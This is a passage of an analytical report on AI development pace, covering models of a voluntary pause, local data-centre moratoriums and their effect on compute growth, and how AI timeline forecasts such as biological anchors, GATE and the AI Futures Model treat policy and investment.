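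Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. They are also sensitive to his assumptions about catastrophe. When he replaced his mild assumptions with the much higher risks in the scenario he started from, an agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive, even though in the main example a paused leader that was overtaken would restart, pass the follower and reach the final level of capability first.

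In Gan's model, a rule that applies to only one country can raise the worldwide risk. Gan tested a rule similar to Amodei's, which requires researchers to use an AI model that is some months old. When he left out the follower, the rule cut the probability of a catastrophe caused by the leader's AI from 75% to 68%. When he included the follower in the race, the rule raised the worldwide probability from 80% to 87%, because it slowed the leader most when AI was already very capable and let the follower catch up. The 75% comes from a scenario, not from data, and the result also assumes that the danger ends when either country reaches the final level.

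### Do incidents attract money?

An incident can also speed up AI development by drawing attention to what a model can do. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra was its first model to reach the company's critical level of cybersecurity capability. Ten days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting. In the same week, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra was using up its compute. Incidents may also create demand for defence. OpenAI expects AI models to protect systems against other AI models, and it sells such models.

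Investors have not visibly punished caution either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay and waiting period, according to a Reuters report that Parekh relays. One morning's price is weak evidence, especially since the shares had been trading for less than two weeks. OpenAI was also still raising money in November, after disclosing most of its incidents. Its revenue was flat that autumn, which may mean it lost some customers, but nobody has shown that the incidents were the reason.

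Governments have responded with both interest and control. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had already asked OpenAI in June to release GPT-5.6 in stages and to let officials approve access customer by customer. The request affected sales but not training. If officials come to see such models as weapons, they may restrict who can use them and still want American laboratories to build better ones sooner.

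The effect of an incident is hard to separate from the effect of the model involved. Customers wanted Astra because it was more capable than earlier models, and that capability was also one reason for the August pause. Spending on AI and the number of serious incidents would therefore tend to rise together even if each incident drove customers away.

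## Can public opposition to data centres slow the frontier?

A frontier laboratory needs data centres with enough power to run its chips, and in the United States local governments usually decide whether to allow them. Residents object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use, noise and the loss of farmland. They also gain few jobs. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of local building freezes, notes that a very large data centre may employ only 50 to 150 permanent staff.

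These freezes, called moratoriums, temporarily stop new building permits. Bommarito counted 222 in 30 states by April 2026, including some proposals. About 207 covered data centres, and most of the rest covered cryptocurrency mining. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) uses a later version of his data, which shows 173 new data centre moratoriums in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. By the end of October there were more than 300.

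Moratoriums have less effect than their number suggests. Their median length in Bommarito's April data was one year. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most are pauses while officials write new rules. Mason, Michigan, lifted its freeze after less than five weeks. Many of the places with moratoriums had no large project to stop. In Virginia, home to the world's largest data centre market, local governments have no legal power to impose a moratorium.

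By 4 November, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured tighter controls in 46, according to a Ballotpedia count that Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. The 46 include both votes for new restrictions and votes against measures that would have helped developers (Ballotpedia, 2026). These places are probably not typical, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents are well organised.

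Two large states have also acted. On 14 July, New York's governor paused permits for up to a year for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, as Jackson and Bernard (2026) explain in *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*. In Texas, the governor ordered an audit of projects awaiting connection to the state's grid, and the audit is adding months of delay.

### Fifty gigawatts in a year

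Data centre construction is still speeding up. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast that the industry will add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. They say 50 gigawatts is about as much as the whole world had built by the end of 2024. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Ontiveros and colleagues are discussing construction worldwide, though Davis and Olson present the forecast as an American figure.

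Nearly half of the capacity forecast for 2027 is already at an advanced stage. Ontiveros and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts at 40 sites, most of them more than half finished. Their company, SemiAnalysis, sells this data. The investor Brad Gerstner has a lower forecast of about 25 gigawatts in 2027, but those 40 sites would supply roughly that much, so new local votes can do little to reduce it.

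New York's order has delayed nearly 1 gigawatt of data centre capacity, according to SemiAnalysis. That is about 2% of the worldwide forecast for 2027, and some of the delayed capacity was probably due after that year.

### Cancelled, delayed or moved

Estimates of the disruption to data centre projects vary because they count different things. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, combines blocked and delayed projects. Its figures appear in Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, and in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Relae counts projects that community opposition stopped, as McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double*. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) draws on public records and financial information.

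| Count | Period | What it includes | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | 2026, to early October | Cancelled | not given | more than $260 billion |

A reported total of $85 billion in cancellations over three years is therefore either far too low or based on a much narrower definition. Relae's own total for projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 is about $271 billion. (Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, prints "million", but the third quarter of 2026 alone came to $64 billion.)

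Much of this money was never likely to become working data centres. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) argue that most cancelled projects had no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. By April, developers had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large new users to the Texas grid, nearly five times its record demand. In the six months to June, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1% for the largest technology companies' own sites and by less than 5% for leased sites. Those forecasts predate New York's order and most of the summer's moratoriums.

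Another research company, Sightline Climate, is more pessimistic. TechSpot (2026) reports its estimate that 30–50% of the American data centres due in 2026 would be late or cancelled, mainly because of shortages of electrical equipment and power. Even if Sightline is right, public opposition would account for only part of these delays and cancellations.

Opposition can do more damage when it delays a funded project. Oracle planned to power Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in New Mexico, with its own gas turbines. The two power plants were designed to stay just under the pollution limit that triggers a stricter permit, but state officials found that the plants could exceed it. After about 7,155 public comments and an order for a hearing, Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells. These still needed a new gas pipeline, and the state refused to let it cross public land. In June, Oracle was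 still promising delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expected no power there until 2029. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from opponents rather than from an ambitious plan.

Other projects move to another site. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, a campaign document, describes one that moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis. A tracker could count that as a cancellation in Tennessee even though the computing power still gets built.

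### From lost sites to slower progress

When the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold in a year, companies add 2.3 units of compute for every unit they had at the start. If opposition prevents a tenth of those additions, they add 2.07 units instead:

$$1 + 0.9\times 2.3 = 3.07 \qquad\qquad \frac{\ln 3.07}{\ln 3.3} \approx 0.94$$

Compute then grows about 6% more slowly in logarithmic terms, and under the proportional rule, so does the time horizon. The table applies this rule to several possible losses, with the recent doubling time of 110 days as the baseline.

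| Share of additions lost | Yearly growth in compute | Slowdown | New doubling time | Behind the old trend after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.25-fold | 1% | 111 days | 4 days |
| 10% | 3.07-fold | 6% | 117 days | 22 days |
| 25% | 2.73-fold | 16% | 131 days | 59 days |
| 50% | 2.15-fold | 36% | 172 days | 131 days |

The longer-term effect depends on whether companies can return to their original plans. If compute grows only 3.07-fold a year, the frontier falls another 22 days behind each year and is 88 days behind after four. If companies instead keep their original construction plans but lose a tenth of each year's planned additions, compute settles about 10% below its planned path and the delay levels off at about 32 days. To cause a lasting slowdown, opposition would have to block a growing share of planned additions.

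These figures probably overstate the effect, because the proportional rule ignores research labour. The table gives losses as shares of new capacity worldwide. If half of that capacity were in the United States, blocking a tenth of American projects would remove 5% of new capacity worldwide and slow compute growth by about 3%.

Losing data centre sites reduces compute only if companies have chips to put in them. Suppose that manufacturers make enough chips to use 45 gigawatts and developers have sites for 50. Losing 10% of the sites would not reduce compute, while losing 20% would reduce it by 11%. SemiAnalysis argues that chips and memory are now the scarcest input. However, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026), which draws on a report by the International Energy Agency, calls power grids the real bottleneck. If that is right, losing almost any site with a grid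 connection reduces compute.

### Research or customers?

A laboratory that gets less compute than it expected can choose what to cut. For example, a laboratory might use 60% of its compute for research and 40% to serve customers. If it loses a tenth of the total, it can cut both uses by a tenth, or it can leave research unchanged and serve only three-quarters as much customer demand.

If data-centre capacity is short, a laboratory has good reasons to protect the share it uses for research. It can raise prices or, as OpenAI and Moonshot did in 2026, turn away new subscribers. It can win those customers back later, but if its next model is weaker, it could lose them to a rival for longer. Frontier laboratories may also be able to outbid other companies for data-centre space.

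They could not protect research this way forever, because lost revenue today may mean fewer chips in a year or two. The design of the rules also matters, because a laboratory can serve customers from many smaller data centres, but its largest training runs need many chips working closely together. A rule like New York's, which applies only above 50 megawatts, could therefore restrict training more than serving customers.

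### Why the votes of 2026 would matter later

Getting from buying land to opening a data centre can take more than four years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. A site that opens in 2027 may therefore have won local support in 2023 or 2024, before the backlash. A town that rejects a new project in late 2026 mostly reduces the compute available around 2030. Any effect on models would come later still, because laboratories need time to train them.

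Some restrictions work faster. Texas's audit affects projects already waiting for power. Of the 348 moratorium texts Bommarito analysed, 77% contained no exemptions, so some could affect projects that had already applied for permits. But legal protections for existing applicants may limit this. Indiana, for example, does not allow a new moratorium to apply to pending applications.

Once a shortage of sites arrived, its effect would build quickly. When compute grows 3.3-fold in a year, about 70% of the installed compute at year's end is new. Companies could put some new chips into old buildings, but they could not sustain that growth for long without new sites and more power. Steady growth in compute during 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the opposition had failed.

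### What it costs to go around

Making data centres pay more would probably slow construction much less than refusing them permission. One proposed campus in Troup County, Georgia, would cost $9.7 billion and draw almost 600 megawatts. If it ran at full power all year, an extra 2 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $105 million to its annual electricity bill, or roughly 1% of its construction cost. *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (News From The States, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in 2026 that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the cost of the electricity they use. Such a charge might even reduce opposition by protecting other customers.

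States are also becoming less generous to data centres. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that 11% of data centre bills in the 2026 legislative sessions offered or increased incentives, down from 32% in his earlier collection of bills. Under the same simple investment equation and capital share as before, a company that lost a 5% sales-tax exemption would want about 7% less capital. It could avoid that loss by building in a state that kept its exemption.

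A company that moves a planned data centre may have to start again with land, permits and a grid connection, and hundreds of local governments now have different rules. Oracle told investors in September that it had backup options and sites in several countries, but data centres abroad have too little spare capacity to quickly replace a large loss of capacity in the United States. On-site power avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it can lead to separate disputes over air pollution and gas pipelines, as it did at Project Jupiter.

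### After the midterms

Many critics of data centres won governorships on 3 November. Of 34 winning governors, 32 favour tighter rules and 12 of those support a ban or moratorium, according to Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). New governors who want pauses or conditions include those of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Michigan and New Mexico. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated the sitting governor after calling for a moratorium until lawmakers add protections for residents, as Herrera (2026) reports in *After the midterms, Big Tech’s AI data center problem*. Governors can influence permits and incentives directly, but many of these promises need new laws.

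Local governments moved first. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 2027 on 9 November, and Boise, Idaho, adopted one the next day, although nobody had applied to build a very large data centre there. State politicians have started to follow:

- In New York, a bill with stricter rules than the governor's order was on its way to her desk in early December, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.
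- Washington's governor backed tighter regulation in the same week, while campaigners asked for a moratorium, as Sundberg (2026) reports in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*.
- Colorado legislators are drafting a moratorium for 2027 but are also considering tax incentives, according to Focal News' *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026).

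In Congress, some leading House Democrats have called for a national moratorium, but President Trump supports the industry and could block one.

OpenAI responded two days after the election with new commitments to the communities where it builds, and asked lawmakers for clear rules. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said it expected the winning candidates to try to keep their promises, and warned that communities could lose tax revenue. Baron Fung, an analyst Herrera interviewed, expects projects to be delayed and relocated but overall growth to continue.

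Polls from before the election also showed broad opposition, including one reported in TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. But data centres were not among the top issues for most voters, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report. The new governors may therefore have room to settle for higher charges and stricter conditions, which would slow construction much less than the pauses some of them promised.

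## Which forecasting methods go wrong by assuming independence?

Local votes on data centres could change how much compute exists in 2030, but most forecasts for that year take the amount as given. Such a forecast gives a date that is too early if an event slows the growth of compute, and too late if an event speeds it up. The direction of the error therefore depends on what the forecaster fixed and what later happened to it.

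| Method | Fixed in advance | Free to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in time horizon or revenue | Rate of growth | Nothing |
| Biological anchors (2020) | Spending on training, price of compute, algorithmic progress | Nothing |
| Compute-centric model (2023) | How fast people raise investment | Research and economic output, as AI automates tasks |
| AI Futures Model (2025 and 2026) | The leading laboratory's compute and staff | Research, as AI automates it |
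| GATE (2025) | Laws and market structure | Investment, research and economic output |

### Extending a line

Extending METR's time-horizon curve by calendar date requires only an assumed doubling time. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which presents the group's own model and compares it with older methods, lists three things this approach leaves out. Compute and staff may grow more slowly as laboratories run short of chips, energy or investors, which would make the forecast dates too early. AI's help with research would make them too late. The horizon might also grow faster than exponentially whatever happens to the inputs, because a system that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon.

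Revenue forecasts work the same way. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that a frontier company's revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. Threefold growth would move the date to late 2033, and twofold growth to 2038. The group gives this method only some weight, because every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off. The trend held into the third quarter of 2026 because a different company took the lead. Anthropic's revenue was by then running at $68 billion a year, ahead of the trend, while OpenAI's stayed near $50 billion through the autumn.

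### Spending decided in advance

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020 used the human brain as a guide to how much compute it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. She then projected when somebody could afford that much, by multiplying three quantities:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{spending on the largest run} \times \text{compute per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

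Cotra set the path of each quantity in advance. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. She based the ceiling on past megaprojects. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* puts the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4% of US output and NASA's peak during the Apollo programme at about 0.8%. Cotra's method had no way to raise spending if AI became profitable or to cut it after an accident.

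So far, the spending growth Cotra assumed looks too slow. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, reports that the cost of the compute used to train frontier models rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. Starting from $1 billion, spending would reach 1% of today's US output in under six years at that pace, compared with almost 17 years at Cotra's. If spending grew 2.8-fold a year, her projection of affordable compute would be about 30 times too low after five years, and her forecast date would be too late.

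The largest runs may not have kept growing like this. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. Laboratories were spending most of their growing compute on other things, such as experiments. A method that tracks only the largest run can therefore miss progress from other sources.

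Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, which the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published in 2023, started from the same estimates of how much compute is necessary, but it let AI change the pace of progress. As AI automates tasks, software and chips improve faster and the economy grows, which leaves more money for training. The median date for AI that can do practically all cognitive work was 2043, ten years earlier than with Cotra's method. Automation explains only part of the difference, because Davidson also allowed higher maximum spending and let large amounts of computation at run time compensate for weaker models.

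A calculation within Davidson's model isolates the effect of automation better. In his best-guess case, going from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them takes about 12 years if only human investment drives progress, and 5 years if AI contributes too. But Davidson still assumes how quickly people raise their investment, and in the model a new law or a market crash can't change that pace. Almost all the responses he included speed up progress, so the model's dates are likely to be too early if society pushes back.

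In practice, Davidson's model has erred towards late dates. The AI Futures Project notes that compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed. With newer data, the model's median moves from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Compute and staff from outside

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the AI Futures Project's best-known work, is a scenario about superhuman AI based on trend extrapolation, war games and expert feedback. Politics matters in the scenario, where governments react to events and the story has both a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. But the path that leads to the two endings is the writers' best guess about one possible future, so it can't show how a different reaction in 2026 would have changed the pace of AI progress.

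The AI Futures Model calculates when AI will be able to replace a laboratory's programmers, then its researchers, and how much faster research becomes at each stage. Its developers project the leading laboratory's compute and human staff beforehand and enter both as inputs. Better AI speeds up research in the model, but the number of chips doesn't fall after a scandal or rise after a boom in sales.

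The team's own accounts show how much these two series affect its forecasts. With median settings, its December 2025 model predicted a superhuman programmer in December 2031, about five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*.

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it reaches the milestone | about 2 years later |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year later |
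| Experimental compute as a separate input | about 1 year later |
| New estimates for other parameters | about 1 year later |

Other assumptions matter far more. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), one parameter, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. A one-year shift is small by comparison, but it results from a single revision to the projected growth, and a legal cap on compute could have a much larger effect. Whitfill and colleagues' compute slowdown model, which assumes a sharper slowdown and no help from AI researchers, gave a four-year delay for month-long tasks.

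In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate how capable AI must be to automate coding. One uses revenue and ties it to capability instead of the calendar, with a tenfold increase for every 15 points on the Epoch index. The index grows 15 points a year, so revenue would grow tenfold a year. If a shortage of data centres halved the index's growth, revenue would grow only 3.2-fold. This improves on extending a line through past revenue, but lower revenue still doesn't reduce compute in the model.

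Kokotajlo was struck that all three ways of estimating the requirement gave him nearly the same date. But all three use the same projection of compute and staff, so their agreement isn't evidence that the projection is right. Halstead noted that the team had not updated those numbers since December, although he had become more optimistic about investment.

### When investment can respond

GATE, a model from Epoch AI, goes furthest in letting money react to AI. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, divide it into three modules:

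- The AI development module turns spending on chips, chip research and software research into effective compute. Research has diminishing returns, and chips cost more when the world tries to expand its stock quickly.
- The automation module splits that compute between training AI systems and running them. More training lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and more computation at run time supplies more "digital workers" for each task.
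- The macroeconomic module combines digital workers with people, machines and natural resources to produce output. Part of the output then pays for more chips and research.

An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions. In the basic version, the planner knows the future perfectly and tries to make people as well off as possible over time. In outline, the planner maximises

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\delta t}\,\frac{c(t)^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}\,dt$$

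where $c$ is consumption per person and $\delta$ is the rate at which people discount the future. A high $\eta$ means that extra consumption is worth much less to people who are already rich, so they are less willing to make sacrifices now for a richer future. Because the planner knows that automation will eventually multiply output, it makes sense to give up a lot of consumption early and build chips before they earn anything.

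As a result, spending on compute in Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its share in March 2025, according to the group's announcement. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and recommends reading the results as a description of how the economy might behave, without relying on the exact numbers.

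Actual spending is far lower. The five largest cloud companies expected capital expenditure of $755 billion in 2026. Even if all of it were for AI, that would be about 0.75% of a $100 trillion world economy, and it would have to grow 13-fold to reach 10%. If their spending doubled every year, as it nearly did from 2025 to 2026, it would reach 10% around 2030. At the slower growth that Wachter and Wachter estimate for 2027, it would take until about 2033.

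GATE tends to predict too much investment too soon, mainly because real investors can't be sure that automation will be profitable. An optional part of the model makes the planner uncertain too. The planner starts with several possible relationships between compute and automation, and drops any that stop fitting the evidence. For example, if the planner assigns three relationships probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the evidence rules out the most likely one, the others rise to 60% and 40%. A cautious planner with these doubts tends to invest less or later.

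The model has no competing companies, so competition can't speed up investment through a race or discourage it through a price war. It also leaves out interest rates, wages and data. Users can test a cap on training runs, a tax on chips or a subsidy for research, but they have to choose these policies themselves. In the model, job losses and accidents caused by AI don't make any law more likely. Erdil and colleagues suggest that a later version might include rules that protect occupations such as judges from automation.

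### Scenarios, surveys and markets

Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, but give no probabilities. They name regulation, public opinion and economic conditions as influences, but consider the direction and size of their effects uncertain. Bengio and colleagues include the scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report* and mention that progress could stall if investment fell sharply. A government can use such scenarios to prepare for different outcomes, but not to work out which outcome its own policy would make more likely.

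The way a report groups its scenarios can also build in an assumption of independence. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts five scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off, then varies adoption and international cooperation within those groups. This suits a department that wants to prepare for whatever AI arrives, but readers can easily forget that adoption and cooperation might affect the pace of AI progress.

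Surveys and prediction markets have a different problem, because they mix everything into one number. Suppose that a forecaster sees a 30% chance of a government-imposed slowdown. She thinks a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 with the slowdown and an 80% chance without it. Her overall forecast is

$$0.3\times 20\% + 0.7\times 80\% = 62\%$$

If her published forecast later falls to 50%, she might now see a 50% chance of a slowdown without having changed her mind about the technology. Or she might have cut her forecast for a world without a slowdown from 80% to 63%. The published number is the same in both cases, but an investor or a regulator would want to know which change caused the drop.

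Survey answers also depend heavily on the question. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of every occupation. A combined forecast from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 50%. The effect of any policy would be hard to find in numbers that vary this much.

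The project's own forecasts were similarly ambiguous. Its supplementary material implied that the dates allowed for government intervention, while some forecasters assumed there would be none. Since August 2026, the project has explicitly given dates for progress that goes "as fast as is technically feasible".

### What a conditional forecast can tell you

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if a named event occurs, while an overall forecast averages over the cases where the event does and doesn't occur. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, people with a strong record on other questions, gave a median of 8%. Their median was 18% on the condition that AI systems came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

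Such systems would probably speed up research, but their arrival would also be a sign that AI was already advancing quickly for other reasons. The forecasters could have added the extra 10 points for either reason.

With laws, the difference can even reverse the apparent effect. Suppose that the technology is equally likely to be easy or hard to improve, and that Congress is more likely to restrict it if it improves quickly:

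| | Easy to improve | Hard to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Congress passes the law | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of the milestone without the law | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of the milestone with the law | 70% | 10% |

The law lowers the chance of the milestone by 20 percentage points in both columns. But the technology is easy in three-quarters of the cases where Congress passes the law, so the milestone arrives in 55% of the cases with the law and only 50% of those without it. Two perfectly accurate conditional forecasts would therefore make the law look slightly helpful to AI progress.

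If Congress decided by tossing a coin, the milestone would arrive 40% of the time with the law and 60% without it. In Pearl's notation,

$$P(\text{milestone}\mid \text{law}) = 0.55 \qquad\qquad P(\text{milestone}\mid do(\text{law})) = 0.40$$

A forecasting site could estimate the causal effect more accurately by asking about the law and the state of the technology together, or by choosing an event whose outcome has little to do with AI, such as a court ruling on a narrow procedural point.

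A simulation can be used both to update on evidence and to estimate the effect of a change, as long as its users don't confuse the two. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) kept only the model runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date in these runs for an AI that could replace all human researchers was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May moved the date later. Selecting runs this way shows which settings of the model fit the evidence, but not what would happen if somebody changed the speedup. Gould and Bostock instead estimated the delay from a 60-day wait by adding the wait to the model and running it again.

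### How past forecasts fared

The deadlines for several forecasts have now passed. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Bengio and colleagues estimate that current frontier training runs cost about $500 million in compute. If that cost grew 2.8-fold a year, it was roughly $180 million at the end of 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon for January 2026. The table also includes results from Lifland and Kokotajlo on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems.

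| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020: largest training run by 2025 | $1 billion | about $500 million |
| Superforecasters, 2022: largest training run by the end of 2024 | $35 million | roughly $180 million |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: SWE-bench score in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Forecasting survey, 2025: SWE-bench score at the end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
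| Cotra, January 2026: time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours (middle 60%: 15–40) | about 40 hours by November |

Respondents to the 2025 survey expected AI companies' combined revenue to be about half of what it turned out to be. Benchmark forecasts for 2025 were slightly too high. ryan_greenblatt had seen good arguments for a time horizon of about 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was little more than two hours.

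The errors then changed direction. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two, because laboratories could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace. About three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Over the following summer, the team judged progress to be 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. By November, METR's evidence implied that AI was speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. Even the most aggressive version of the team's model, from August, had put the chance of a speedup that large below 4%.

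The largest of these misses came from investment and from AI's help with research, both of which a trend line through past capabilities leaves out. No law or accident explains any of the misses. A model that includes AI's help can also miss, as the 4% figure shows. But METR's estimate may be too high, in which case the model did better than it seems.

### The case for a simple line

Simple extrapolation is most defensible over short periods. Suppose the time horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, and an event immediately lengthens the doubling time to 7 months. A forecast that ignored this change would be about 7 months too early for month-long tasks, which are two doublings away, and about 19 months too early for year-long tasks, which are more than five and a half doublings away. In practice, the error for month-long tasks would probably be smaller, because companies have already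 ordered or built much of the compute for the next year.

The AI Futures Project suggests as a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's trend goes back to 2019, so the rule would support extrapolating it until the early 2030s. The faster trend began only around September 2024, so the rule supports extending it until about the beginning of 2029. Extending the faster trend to 2035 therefore relies on much more than the past data.

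Mistakes are also easier to find in a model with few parameters. METR's simpler model has 8, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and the August update includes an even simpler one with three. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain beyond normal speed was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace programmers when the speedup reached 20-fold. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts fully automated coding in the spring of 2028. Readers who expect a compute shortage to stretch the doubling time to eight months can easily redo the calculation, which moves the date to the middle of 2029.

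Simple methods have been only partly successful. Extending the old seven-month doubling time from GPT-5 to November 2026 gave a time horizon of only about 10 hours, and using the faster 2025 rate gave about 24. The actual figure was about 40, so the recent rate gave a much closer estimate, but one that was still too low. Political forecasts have done worse. Lifland and colleagues said their biggest error in *AI 2027* was about the public prominence of AI, and the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as they had forecast. Adding politics to a model may therefore make it less accurate, even if it also makes the model more realistic.

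That is a reason to keep the central forecast simple, but it can still be conditional. Adding an assumption such as "if compute keeps growing at least threefold a year" hardly complicates a straight-line forecast, and it lets readers know when to stop trusting the line. Without that assumption, the Lucas critique applies in full to any use of the line to judge a cap on compute.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

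In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the failure by making depositors withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. AI forecasts can work similarly. If investors believe AI will soon do most office work, they pay for chips that help make it happen. GATE includes this mechanism, since its planner builds compute years before it pays off. Laboratories have a stake in such beliefs, and the AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have given some of the earliest dates for human-level AI, 2027 and 2028.

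Believing that AI will progress quickly isn't enough to get chip factories built, and investors who expect too much may pull out when the revenue doesn't appear. An overconfident forecast could therefore speed up AI for a few years and then slow it down.

Publishing a forecast can also make it less likely to come true. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* to be accurate, but they also hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards a good future. AI Futures Project has since published proposals for slowing American AI development, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. The November update predicts AI that can replace human researchers in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and calls for such a slowdown. If governments take the advice, this AI will not arrive in 2027, and the forecasters will welcome the delay.

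A forecaster who can predict the reaction could in principle allow for it. Suppose that a milestone would arrive in 12 months if nobody did anything. The government reacts to a public forecast of $T$ months by imposing a delay of half the difference between $T$ and 24 months. The milestone then arrives after

$$12 + \tfrac{1}{2}(24 - T) = 24 - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

months. A public forecast of 12 months leads to an actual wait of 18, so it looks six months too early. A forecast of 16 months leads to a wait of exactly 16. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast of this kind generally exists if people's reactions change smoothly with it. But to find it, the forecaster has to know how the government will react, and nobody has a good estimate of that for AI.

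The AI Futures Project now states that its forecast assumes no serious slowdown, so it doesn't have to predict the reaction. But if a serious slowdown does happen, in 2027 for example, nobody can score the forecast, because there is no way to tell what would have happened without one.
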